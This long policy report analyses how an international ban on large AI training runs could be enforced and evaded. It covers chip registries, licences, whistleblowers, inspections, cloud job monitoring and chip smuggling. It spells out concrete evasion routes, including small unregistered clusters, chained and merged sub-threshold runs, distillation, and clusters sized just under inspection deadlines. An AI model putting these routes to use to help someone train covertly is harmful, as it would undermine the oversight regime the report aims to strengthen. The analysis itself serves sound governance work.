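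The Chip Security Act would only partly help enforce a training ban. It is meant to keep American chips out of China, so it would not cover chips that stay in the United States, where an evader could also build a network. Its requirements may also be loose. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirements and lets it choose among several methods, so the department could settle for periodic audits without any location checks. Rehman has no legal training, but the passages quoted in the paper support this reading.

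A worldwide ban would need similar rules everywhere and China's cooperation. The American government is developing chip tracking to use against China, which may make it harder to persuade Beijing to accept the same technology in a treaty.

### Licences that expire

A location check helps only if someone follows up a suspicious result. Some researchers propose an automatically enforced licence. A chip would run only while its licence was valid, and its owner would have to renew the licence with the authorities at regular intervals. Of the controls discussed here, this one deals most directly with hidden chips, because if the owner of a hidden node did not dare to ask for a renewal, the chips would stop working even if nobody knew where they were.

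*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design with thousands of small security circuits spread across the chip. Each stores an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes and can independently check whether a new licence is genuine. A circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed case around the chip to monitor everything that goes in and out. It might be attached to existing chips, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one form of this design in less than two years.

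Nobody has built a working licence system of this kind. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop on-chip controls, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If the companies started now, the controls would become widespread between 2032 and 2034. Older chips would keep working without a licence unless inspectors found them and added the external device. Rahman points out that an evader could also combine new, tracked chips with old, untracked ones, since recent training methods can use different types of chip in the same run.

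The chips would also have to resist tampering by governments, which no current AI chip can be trusted to do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests a more modest standard, modelled on nuclear safeguards, under which inspectors only need to be able to tell that someone has tampered with the hardware. This makes sense for a known data centre that inspectors visit regularly, but it does not help with a hidden node that nobody inspects.

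### Limits on links between chips

Chips could also refuse to communicate with chips outside an approved group. Rahman describes a proposal called "fixed set", which would restrict fast connections to groups that the authorities had approved in advance. He writes that it would directly block the communication that DiLoCo depends on. That is doubtful, because DiLoCo does not need fast connections. Each participant in Covenant-72B uploaded about 2 gigabytes for every 20 minutes of training, so the average upload speed was only about

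16 × 10^9 bits ÷ 1,200 seconds ≈ 13 Mbps.

A rule that restricted only connections of data-centre speed would leave this traffic alone.

A stricter version, suggested in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, could work. It would let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate freely with each other but allow very little data in or out. The external connection would be fast enough for the text that a model exchanges with its users, but too slow for training updates. The report considers this one of the more promising ideas because it needs only small changes to existing technology and inspectors would not have to see anyone's code.

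The bandwidth limit would have to be strict, because Rahman estimates that costs become prohibitive for most evaders only at about 10 Mbps per node. A limit at that level would seriously hinder pre-training unless better compression overcame it.

Reinforcement learning would be harder to block, because its nodes send back only text. A bandwidth limit that allowed an ordinary chatbot service would also allow that traffic. At 10 Mbps, each node would need 14 hours to download each new version of a model with 32 billion parameters, which would slow the training but not prevent it.

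The greater weakness is that the simple form of the limit requires inspectors on site. It could keep a registered data centre from joining a secret run, but the authorities cannot install it on a node they have not found. A limit built into the chip would take just as long to develop as a licence.

### Rewards for informants

Whistleblower programmes need no new hardware and would also cover chips already in use. Rahman models his proposal on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays people who report financial fraud between 10% and 30% of the resulting penalties and protects them from retaliation. That programme has recovered billions of dollars.

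A similar programme for AI chips may follow. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in 2025, would let people report illegal chip exports anonymously and reward them for it. The Senate had passed it by the time Rahman wrote, although it is not one of the three bills that Scott cleared for the defence bill. It covers only exports, and Rahman recommends a parallel programme for illegal training runs. The draft agreement already includes rewards and safe harbour for researchers who come forward.

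Distributed training is more exposed to informants than centralized training because every extra site needs people to equip and maintain it. The memory limit and the whistleblower programme reinforce each other because an evader who has to run more sites has to involve more people. This is the best argument for combining controls, and it is convincing for a network of hundreds of nodes. It hardly applies to two nodes, which a few trusted engineers could maintain.

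Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups but low against states. A government can choose loyal staff, watch them closely and punish their families, and a foreign reward is hard to collect from inside such a country. Baker and colleagues call the programmes' effectiveness unclear, since it depends on the number of accomplices and how loyal they remain. They would add formal interviews with scientists and engineers, in which inspectors look for inconsistencies, but these also depend on whether the staff can lie convincingly.

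### Inspections at short notice

A challenge inspection is a visit to a suspected site with little warning. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could inspect sites chosen at random or because of a specific suspicion. Rahman cites nuclear arms control as a precedent, saying that the United States and Russia carried out 18 inspections a year of each other's nuclear facilities between 2011 and 2022. Those inspectors knew which bases to visit, but a coalition looking for hidden nodes would first need a tip.

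The tip could come from an informant, a gap in the registry, or financial records. Rahman suggests checking AI hardware purchases for signs of splitting, as banks do with deposits. He thinks investigators would easily notice a private company that spent hundreds of millions of dollars. They would have more trouble noticing a network that cost $1.6 million.

Rehman argues that inspectors should arrive at unpredictable times and without long notice. He criticizes the Chip Security Act because its "periodic" audits might give owners time to move the evidence. Rahman adds that inspectors should visit all the suspected nodes of a network at the same time, since closing one site would warn the owner without ending the run.

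One successful inspection could expose a whole network, because a node may contain evidence of what it was connected to. This gives inspections an advantage over location checks, which don't show what work a chip is doing. A government could refuse to admit inspectors, but Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal itself as a violation, as nuclear agreements do. The coalition would then not have to prove what was inside the building.

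### How the controls compare

Rahman gives the measures he recommends separate ratings for private groups and for states. He rejects internet traffic monitoring as ineffective and general caps on internet speed as far too burdensome. He discusses expiring licences and link limits as part of chip tracking and does not rate them on their own.

| Control | Does it exist? | Against private groups | Against states |
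|---|---|---|---|
| Memory limit | Only in MIRI's draft | Medium | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | NVIDIA software for some overseas clouds; US bill pending | High | Medium |
| Expiring licences | No | Not rated | Not rated |
| Limits on links between chips | No | Not rated | Not rated |
| Whistleblower rewards | For financial fraud, not for illegal training | High | Low |
| Challenge inspections | In nuclear arms control, not for AI | Medium | Medium |

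The ratings are Rahman's own judgments and do not come from his simulator. They also assume that governments have fully implemented each measure, which has not happened with any of them. The ratings do not distinguish between large and small networks, although nearly every control works better against large ones. A private group with two nodes would face much lower risks than a "high" rating suggests, while a group with 600 nodes would have to deceive suppliers, banks and a large workforce for up to two years.

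Rahman gives none of the controls a high rating against states. Baker and colleagues would answer that a state has to defeat all the layers at once, but this is less reassuring if several layers can fail for the same reason. For example, a chip that never entered the registry has no recorded location to check, and inspectors have no reason to look for it. Informants and foreign intelligence provide the most independent protection because they do not depend on the registry. But Rahman gives informants his lowest rating in the table against a government that recruits its own staff and guards its own sites. The coalition would then have to rely mainly on its spies until chips with built-in licences replace those in use today.

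## Whether runs below the limit can be added together

Combining several runs that each stay below the training limit is harder to detect than splitting one large run across nodes, because the nodes don't exchange data during training. A developer could train one saved model further through many short runs, merge models trained in parallel, or build on a model that someone else has published. Whether this gets around the ban depends on how good the final model is and how the rules count its compute.

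### Continuing from a saved model

Training programs regularly save the model's parameters to a file, along with the optimizer state, which is the set of running averages that guide the next updates. A program that loads this file continues where the last one stopped, so a chain of short runs produces the same model as one long run on the same data, provided the developer plans settings such as the step size for the whole chain. *Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) found that even discarding the optimizer state between two phases of training made almost no difference.

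Chained runs add up perfectly, so a hundred runs of 10^22 FLOP are worth one run of 10^24. But each run needs the result of the one before, so they cannot overlap. On an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s, each takes 7.3 days, and

100 × 7.3 days = 730 days,

which is the same two years that a single run would take. Passing the model from one cluster to another does not help, because only one of them works at a time. Chaining gets around a limit on each run but not around the cluster limit.

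Counting runs together would matter more at a registered site. A cluster of 1,000 H100s performs 10^22 operations in less than three hours. If the coalition counted each run separately, the owner could finish a hundred runs of that size in 12 days, for a total of 10^24 operations, without asking permission. Inspectors watching the chips would see almost constant training, but they would need a rule that made it illegal.

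The runs in a chain can also have different owners, as they did in the Teutonic contest. The rule would then have to add up runs across owners.

### Why most models cannot simply be averaged

Merging could save time because the separate runs can take place at the same time. The simplest method sets each parameter in the merged model to the mean of the corresponding parameters in the original models. This usually fails when the original models started from different random parameters.

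Separately trained models average poorly because a network can store the same knowledge in many arrangements. Each layer contains thousands of units in an arbitrary order. If a programmer swaps two units along with all their connections, the network computes exactly the same function. Two models might both learn to recognize French, one with its 12th unit and the other with its 3,000th. Averaging the models blends the first model's French unit with an unrelated unit in the second, and what both units had learned is lost. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) describes a conjecture that separately trained models would average well if someone first put their units in matching order.

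*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) tested this idea on two small language models trained from scratch. It measured the loss barrier, which is the highest loss on the straight line between two models minus the average of their own losses. Without matching, the barrier was 4.35, which multiplies perplexity by about 77 if loss is measured in nats, as is usual. Matching the models' internal units first lowered the barrier to 1.57, which still multiplies perplexity by almost five. A method that learned the best match from text did better, and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) extends this approach to much larger public models.

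An evader does not need any of this, because they control all the runs and can start them from the same partly trained model. Li and colleagues found that when models shared only their random starting parameters, their average had a perplexity in the thousands. When the models branched off from a partly trained model, the average worked. The shared training probably settles which unit does what, and later training leaves most of that arrangement in place.

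### Training experts from a common start

Branch-Train-Merge starts with a seed model trained on mixed text. The developer copies it once for each subject area, such as law or computer code, and trains each copy, called an expert, separately on that area. A program then runs several experts on the same text and combines their predictions, giving more weight to the experts that predicted the preceding words well.

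Li and colleagues compared eight such experts with a single model of the same size as one expert, trained with as much compute as all the experts and their seed together. At 1.3 billion parameters per expert, the group reached an average perplexity of 14.6, compared with 16.3 for the single model. When the researchers divided the text at random instead of by subject, the group did worse than the single model, with a perplexity of 18.9. In a larger test, 64 experts matched a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with 2.5 times as much computing time.

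Running many whole models takes a lot of compute. In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) combined the experts into one mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has several alternative blocks and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. They started from Llama-2 7B, Meta's public model, and trained separate experts on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. They then put the experts' blocks side by side, averaged the other parameters, and trained the whole model on another 80 billion tokens so that the router could learn which blocks to choose. The combined model averaged 47.9 across a set of tests, compared with 47.3 for a mixture-of-experts model trained jointly from the start with slightly more compute.

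The final joint stage took 23% of the compute and needs the whole model in one place, which is a problem for an evader. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) removes this stage. Each expert is trained alongside a frozen copy of the seed model's blocks, so all the experts learn to work with the same blocks and therefore with one another. The researchers trained a seed model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, then each expert on 50 billion tokens. With four sets of data and a brief adjustment of the router, the merged model scored 47.8, compared with 46.3 for a jointly trained model using the same compute and 51.5 for one using twice as much. Without the router adjustment, the merged model scored 46.7.

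DiPaCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, falls between merging and DiLoCo. It trains 256 overlapping paths through a network, each with 150 million parameters, and the nodes periodically average the parts that their paths share. It outperformed a single model with about a billion parameters after the same number of steps. But the comparison did not hold total compute equal, so it does not show whether small runs can be added together.

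Merging can also combine experts trained with reinforcement learning. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) added experts in mathematics, code, tool use and safety to a 7-billion-parameter model. They trained the mathematics and code experts separately, each with further pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The merged model scored 49.1, compared with 50.5 for one retrained on all the new data together. It was equally good at mathematics but clearly worse at code (49.9 against 59.6).

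| Method | Size of each expert | Merged model | Jointly trained model | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch-Train-Merge | 1.3 billion | 14.6 | 16.3 | Perplexity (lower is better) |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 7 billion | 47.9 | 47.3 | Test average |
| FlexOlmo, four sets of data | 7 billion | 47.8 | 46.3 | Test average |
| Morrison and colleagues | 7 billion | 49.1 | 50.5 | Test average |
| KALAVAI | 1 billion | 2.090 | 2.097 | Loss (lower is better) |

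The last row comes from *KALAVAI* (Kumaresan, 2026), which compared three experts trained from the same early version of a public model with one model that used their combined compute. The results were almost equal, but the test was tiny. Each expert was trained on about 8 million tokens, so training all three took about 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP, less than 1/60,000 of the level at which monitoring would begin.

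### Has a merged model matched one large run?

The larger experiments show that a developer can split up the last part of training, but they provide little evidence about splitting up all of it. Separate runs appear to add up well in the table, and *Expert Merging* (2025) also reports that merged experts sometimes beat a model trained on all their data. In the larger experiments, however, most of the training took place before the experts separated. Branch-Train-MiX started from Llama-2 7B, which had already been trained on 2 trillion tokens, using about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. Its three experts added 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP in total. In FlexOlmo, the seed model took 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, and each expert added roughly 2 × 10^21.

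Li and colleagues combined eight expert models that had no shared training. Together, the experts beat a single model on average, with a perplexity of 15.6 compared with 16.3, as long as the program mixed their predictions instead of averaging their parameters. This is the best evidence that fully separate runs can be added together. However, the experiments used at most 7,000 hours of chip time on older NVIDIA V100s, which is only about 3 × 10^21 FLOP even at full speed.

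The single model was also easy to beat, because it was no larger than one of the experts. A developer with eight times the compute would normally train a larger model. In a smaller experiment, Kumaresan did compare merged experts with a larger single model. Merging three experts of 410 million parameters each reduced loss by 7.7% compared with the best of them alone. A single model with 1.4 billion parameters, slightly more than the three combined, reduced it by 10.9%. That model's training was not limited to the same compute, so this comparison is not quite fair either. But it suggests that part of the benefit of merging comes from having more parameters, which a centralized developer can have too.

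Merging also gives diminishing returns. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how the loss falls as researchers average more experts, and fitted the curve

L(k) = L∞ + A ÷ (k + b),

where k is the number of experts and A and b are constants. L∞ is the loss that the merged model would approach with an unlimited number of experts. With nine available, the first six provided about 90% of the improvement. Li and colleagues found that the benefits kept growing up to 64 experts, but they chose experts to suit each text and did not average all of them equally. Both results are bad news for someone who hopes to average a hundred similar runs into one powerful model. To go on gaining, an evader would need a hundred distinct subjects with enough good text in each.

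Long separate training also makes experts harder to merge, because their weights diverge. When Morrison and colleagues gave ordinary models long separate training and then averaged them, the result scored 6.5, far below the starting model's 31.3. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) found a milder effect. Fine-tuning language experts for 2,048 steps instead of 256 raised their own accuracy from 78.2% to 81.9% but lowered the merged model's accuracy by at least 2.4%. The effect depends on the merging method. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) found that experts trained for longer gave better merged models when the method kept only some of each expert's changes. Routers avoid much of the problem by keeping the experts' blocks separate, but the finished model then needs more computation to run. FlexOlmo's version with three experts needs 2.5 times as much per token as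 an ordinary model of the same base size.

Merged models have matched jointly trained ones that used the same compute, but only in small experiments, and usually after a long period of shared training. At scales near 10^24 FLOP, no merged model has matched the best single model that the same total compute could have produced. An evader with internet connections would do better to average the copies every few minutes, as DiLoCo does. Merging only once, at the end, has the advantage of leaving almost no traffic to notice.

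### Starting from a published model

Merging requires a shared starting point, which anyone can get for free by downloading a public model. Further training can then take very little compute for what it achieves. The additional training in Branch-Train-MiX, including the joint stage, took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. It raised the average score of Llama-2 7B from 40.7 to 47.9, above the 45.4 of Llama-2 13B, which had taken about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP to train from scratch. The gain came mainly from better data in mathematics and code. The additional training used less than a quarter of the 10^23 FLOP that the MIRI draft allows for post-training an existing model.

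Merging could multiply that allowance if the limit applied to each expert separately. Suppose twenty owners of unregistered clusters downloaded the same model and each trained one expert for ten weeks. Together they would perform 2 × 10^24 operations without exchanging anything until the end. Each expert would receive about twelve times as much separate training as the mathematics expert in Branch-Train-MiX, and nobody has shown that experts would still merge well after that much. But the owners would risk little by trying, since each would still have a usable expert if the merge failed.

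For the strongest public models, 10^23 FLOP is a small addition. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters on each token, so the allowance would pay for

10^23 ÷ (6 × 37 × 10^9) ≈ 450 billion tokens,

or 3% of the text in its original training. The full model would not fit on an unregistered node, so a small evader would have to choose a smaller model or split this one across many sites.

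Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that starting from a public model is not yet a serious way around compute limits. They assume that dangerous abilities might appear at about 100 times the compute of current models, so starting from one would save only about 1% of the compute needed. The argument is sound if danger depends on total compute, but weaker if a modest amount of reinforcement learning on an existing model can produce abilities that pre-training did not.

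Distillation needs even less compute. A developer collects answers from a strong model and trains a weaker one to imitate them. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a public model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 worked solutions generated by one of Google's Gemini models. This roughly doubled its score on a difficult mathematics competition. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, a cluster size that the MIRI draft leaves unregistered. Even at full 16-bit speed, the chips would have performed only 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP in that time, 1/400 of the level at which monitoring begins.

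The Chinese company DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning in its 2025 report on its R1 model. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers scored 72.6% on the same competition. A model of the same size trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead scored 47%. The distilled model's compute total does not include the compute used to train R1.

The draft allows people to go on using existing models, so a ban would leave plenty of teachers for distillation. Distillation could spread the abilities of the best models to small ones that anyone can run, and no limit on training FLOP would stop it. On its own, though, it mostly passes on what the teacher can already do. To surpass the teacher, a developer would have to select the best of many attempts and train on those, which is a form of reinforcement learning and takes much more compute.

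### How the rules count connected runs

The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, does not make clear whether connected runs count as one. It defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", and its examples include curriculum training, which has several stages, and large hyperparameter searches, which consist of many trial runs with different settings. An inspector could reasonably conclude that a chain of runs is also one process. But neither the definitions nor the article on training explains when one run ends and the next begins, so someone who trained a model for a week, stopped for a month and then continued could claim to have done two runs.

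The definition of post-training adds to the confusion because it covers any run "executed after a model's pre-training", which might describe every run in a chain except the first. Each of those later runs would then be limited to 10^23 FLOP, but the number of runs would not be limited. The drafters' notes say that the lower limit is meant for models that existed before the agreement. Merging fits the definitions even less well, because each expert has its own parameters, and averaging the experts takes only a few operations per parameter.

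Better wording could close this gap. The draft lets the coalition's technical body propose changes to its definitions, and either the United States or China could veto them. A suitable clause would apply the limit to the total compute used since the agreement took effect to train a model and every model it was made from. It would have to exclude earlier training, because training DeepSeek-V3 and many other public models already took more than 10^24 FLOP, and counting that compute would ban any fine-tuning of them.

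Existing laws already count compute cumulatively. The European Union's AI Act applies its threshold of 10^25 FLOP to the total compute used to train a model. The act's preamble includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data in that total. A European developer therefore cannot avoid the threshold by stopping and restarting a training run, and has to count the compute used to generate text for a student model. The MIRI draft probably leaves out that compute, because generating text does not change parameters.

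The EU's rule is looser when a model changes hands. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the duties of a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Three companies in a row could each add 30% of the original compute, nearly doubling the total, without any of them crossing the one-third threshold. The rule makes sense for a law about paperwork and safety testing because it spares thousands of small companies that fine-tune public models, but in a ban it would let a series of companies train a model well past the limit.

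California's SB 53 also uses a cumulative total, which counts compute from the original training run and from any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes a developer later makes to the model. This covers successive runs by a single developer, and the wording seems to cover a developer who starts from another company's model. The law does not mention merging models or synthetic data.

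| Rule | Successive runs by one developer | Further training of another developer's model | Generating text to train on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Unclear | Up to 10^23 FLOP for models older than the agreement | Probably not counted |
| EU AI Act and guidelines | Added together | New duties above a third of the original compute | Counted |
| California's SB 53 | Added together | Apparently added to the original run | Not mentioned |

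A counting rule works only if someone knows the model's training history, because the finished parameters do not show how many operations produced them. Before approving a monitored run, inspectors would see which model it started from and could ask where that model came from. They would not see a series of runs that all stayed below the monitoring level on unregistered chips.

### Finding split jobs in the cloud

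Many developers rent their chips, and Seferis and Fist think cloud companies' records could reveal most compute structuring. They consider jobs run one after another, jobs that run side by side and exchange updates, and training disguised as something else.

Their method has two stages. The first compares each job with three thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above only some counts as possible training. The threshold for total operations has to be well below the legal one, because small jobs can add up. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, they suggest 10^24.

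In the second stage, a program gathers all of a customer's suspicious jobs. It adds up those that follow one another and those that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If the total number of operations or the combined speed is too high, inspectors take a closer look. Splitting a run into a sequence of jobs does not help the customer, since the pieces add up to the same total. Disguising the jobs does little either, because the customer can add fake activity but cannot remove the computation that training needs.

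The method rests on several assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host a frontier training run.
- They can measure each job's computation and data traffic without reading the customer's code.
- They verify their customers' identities.
- They report large jobs to one another or to a central regulator.
- Customers want their models within about 18 months.

Seferis and Fist say the companies already collect most of the measurements, though reporting is only partly in place. They expect the main obstacle to be political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to cooperate. A coalition that had agreed on a training ban would presumably have solved that problem. Shared reports would then make it much harder to hide a run by dividing it among several companies, the case that worried Kryś and colleagues.

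Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method fails in one case, when separate jobs exchange almost no data. Their example is Branch-Train-MiX, which they note nobody had tried at the scale of frontier models. FlexOlmo has since made this weakness more serious by removing the joint training stage. Seferis and Fist were less worried about DiLoCo, since even a thousandfold reduction in traffic would leave regular, recognizable exchanges. That still seems right for a cloud company watching its own network. But they also relied on experiments having reached only about a billion parameters, and Covenant-72B has since gone far beyond that.

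Their assumptions also suit thresholds of 10^26 FLOP better than a ban at 10^24. If the first-stage threshold were again 100 times lower than the legal one, it would be 10^22, which 16 H100s reach in about a week. Far more than ten companies can rent out 16 H100s, and many ordinary customers use that many. The speed threshold would cause even more false alarms. Seferis and Fist want it low enough that illegal training would take at least three years, by which time they expect the rest of the field to have moved on. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, that means

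10^24 ÷ (3 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.1 × 10^16 operations per second,

or about 11 H100s at the speed MIRI's drafters assume. Inspectors would have to look into almost every customer with two standard servers. And under a ban the field would move on slowly, if at all, so a three-year run might still be worthwhile.

None of this applies to hardware that the developer owns, because there is no cloud company to check the customer's identity, record the jobs or report them to a regulator. In principle, measurements such as power use and temperature can distinguish training from other work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports 98.2% accuracy, but on privately owned chips the method needs built-in protection to stop the owner from falsifying the readings. The nodes in Rahman's scenarios are privately owned, so the authorities would have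 to find them through a chip registry or an informant before adding anything up.

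## Whether enough chips could stay unregistered

Someone who trains in secret on their own hardware needs chips that the authorities either never register or never link to one another. They would need only a tiny share of the world's AI chips. The table compares the networks Rahman modelled with two world totals, Epoch AI's late-2025 estimate of 15.7 million H100-equivalents and a rough extrapolation of 50 million for late 2026.

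| Target | Nodes | H100-equivalents | Share of 15.7 million | Share of 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI training limit, 10^24 | 2 | 32 | 0.0002% | 0.00006% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 112 | 0.0007% | 0.0002% |
| 10^25 | 34 | 544 | 0.003% | 0.001% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 625 | 9,850 | 0.06% | 0.02% |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 75,300 | 0.5% | 0.15% |

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier, so they sold about 13 million in 2025 alone. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, 2026 would add about 33 million, for a total of about 53 million by the end of the year.

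These totals are uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. It includes retired chips but leaves out smaller manufacturers and ordinary graphics cards. Even so, an error of a factor of 1.5 would still leave every share in the table under 1%.

A registry would have to be almost perfectly complete to rule out such small amounts by counting alone. If it missed one chip in a thousand, the missing chips would amount to 50,000 H100-equivalents, enough for about 90 of the 34-node networks. They would probably belong to many different owners, though, and an evader would have to gather them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and a government can register those chips by dealing with five companies. The evader's chips would more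 likely come from the other 29%, which was still almost 6 million H100-equivalents.

### How small a site inspectors can find

The MIRI drafters expect sites to become hard to find below some size between 100 and 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly because smaller sites use less electricity. An H100 draws 700 watts, and a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips. A site with 10,000 H100s therefore needs about 14 megawatts and its own substation, while a node of 16 needs about 22 kilowatts, which an ordinary commercial building can supply.

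The draft's main text gives governments 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, but an appendix by Scher and colleagues describes a slower plan that starts with the largest sites. The table compares the plan's deadlines with how long a cluster of each size would take to reach the training limit.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for finding clusters above this size | Use of satellite images |
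|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Somewhat useful |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | None |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | None |

The deadlines roughly match the training times, so a cluster just above each size could barely finish a forbidden run before its deadline, but a cluster just below one of the sizes has far more time. With 90 H100s, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 130 days, and the appendix allows two years to find clusters of that size. The owner could complete five such runs in a single room, without distributed training. The 120-day deadline would prevent this if governments could meet it.

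For small sites, inspectors would have to rely on records and informants. The drafters rate supply-chain records, black-market monitoring and whistleblowers as very useful for checking on another country, even for clusters of 16 chips. They reason that governments would sign such an agreement only if many people already feared advanced AI, so insiders would be willing to report a secret project. Rahman, by contrast, gives whistleblower programmes a low rating against states. The disagreement is partly about politics, because the drafters' argument depends on more public alarm than exists now.

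### What chip smuggling shows

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had still moved 660,000 H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's computing power. It is also almost nine times what Rahman's largest network needs, and the low end of the interval is almost four times what that network needs.

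Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two methods. The first starts from court documents and news reports about chips that left legal supply chains, adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, and gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each seems to sell, and gives about 700,000. The main uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumes it is between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

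Earlier estimates were lower but used less evidence. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. It warned that the sellers' claims were probably unreliable.

Two cases account for almost 90% of the known total, and prosecutors have not proved either in court. In March 2026, American authorities arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, and two colleagues. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, prosecutors allege that the three used faked documents to divert servers worth $2.5 billion to China in 2024 and 2025, and deceived the auditors. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips. NVIDIA could account for only about 86,000 of them at the company's sites.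 Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department has taken over the investigation.

Small deals seem to escape notice more often than large ones. Only three of the twelve cases in Epoch AI's list of diverted chips involve fewer than the 544 H100-equivalents that the 34-node network needs, and those three total fewer than 150. Yet reporters found 70 to 100 sellers in China, many of whom handled dozens of chips a month. A single purchase large enough for the two-node network would be ordinary in that market. Inspections do not always prevent large diversions either. One broker's $120 million order led NVIDIA to send staff to check the installation, but the chips still appear on Epoch AI's list.

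Penalties are a poor measure of how well governments catch chip smugglers. Fortune (2026) reports nearly $420 million in U.S. penalties and forfeitures over 12 months for smuggling semiconductor technology to China, but the large cases it describes involve chipmaking equipment and design software.

Trade records can reveal the flow of chips after they have moved. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, has also mapped active routes, including purchases by Chinese universities. Such work can show that chips are missing and who handled them, but finding the building where they ended up is harder.

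Smuggling into China is an imperfect guide to how a global ban would work, because selling the chips is legal once they are inside China. Dealers can advertise, and the police have no reason to stop them. Under the MIRI draft, China would help lead the search for chips, and a private buyer there would face much greater risks. But smuggling has already created a large stock of chips whose owners have reason to conceal how they got them, and the coalition would have to find those chips before it could claim that its registry was complete.

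### How discovery depends on the number of sites

A simple calculation shows why two nodes are so much harder to catch than hundreds. Assume that each site has a 1% chance per year of exposing the operation, whatever happens at the other sites. The 1% is purely an assumption. With n sites operating for t years, the chance of at least one exposure is

1 − 0.99^(n × t).

Over two years this comes to about 4% for 2 sites, 50% for 34 and more than 99.9% for 625. The table shows the results for rates ten times lower and ten times higher.

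| Sites | 0.1% a year | 1% a year | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 4% | 34% |
| 7 | 1.4% | 13% | 77% |
| 34 | 7% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 625 | 71% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

By the same formula, inspectors would need a yearly detection rate per site of about 0.2% for 625 sites, 3.3% for 34 and 44% for 2 to have a 90% chance of exposing the operation within two years. A coalition could be confident of catching the largest networks even with quite poor inspections, but no plausible improvement would make it as confident of catching two ordinary-looking server rooms.

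Training faster does not lower the evader's risk of exposure in this model, because the risk depends on the number of sites multiplied by the number of years, and finishing four times sooner takes at least four times as many sites. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in six months would take about ten nodes and carry a 5% chance of exposure instead of 4%.

### Linked exposures and lost sites

Real sites would not be independent, because they would share suppliers, managers and funding. One bookkeeper or one investigated supplier could expose them all at once. If every exposure came from a common cause like this, 34 sites would be no riskier than one, and at 1% a year the chance of exposure over two years would be 2% instead of 50%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how independent the sites are, which nobody can check in advance.

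An operation also carries risks that don't depend on the number of sites, because someone has to buy the chips, write the training program and use the finished model. If these risks add a 5% chance of exposure each year, the two-year risk rises from 4% to 13% for two sites, but only from 50% to 54% for 34. In a small network, the people running the operation may therefore be more likely to expose it than the sites are.

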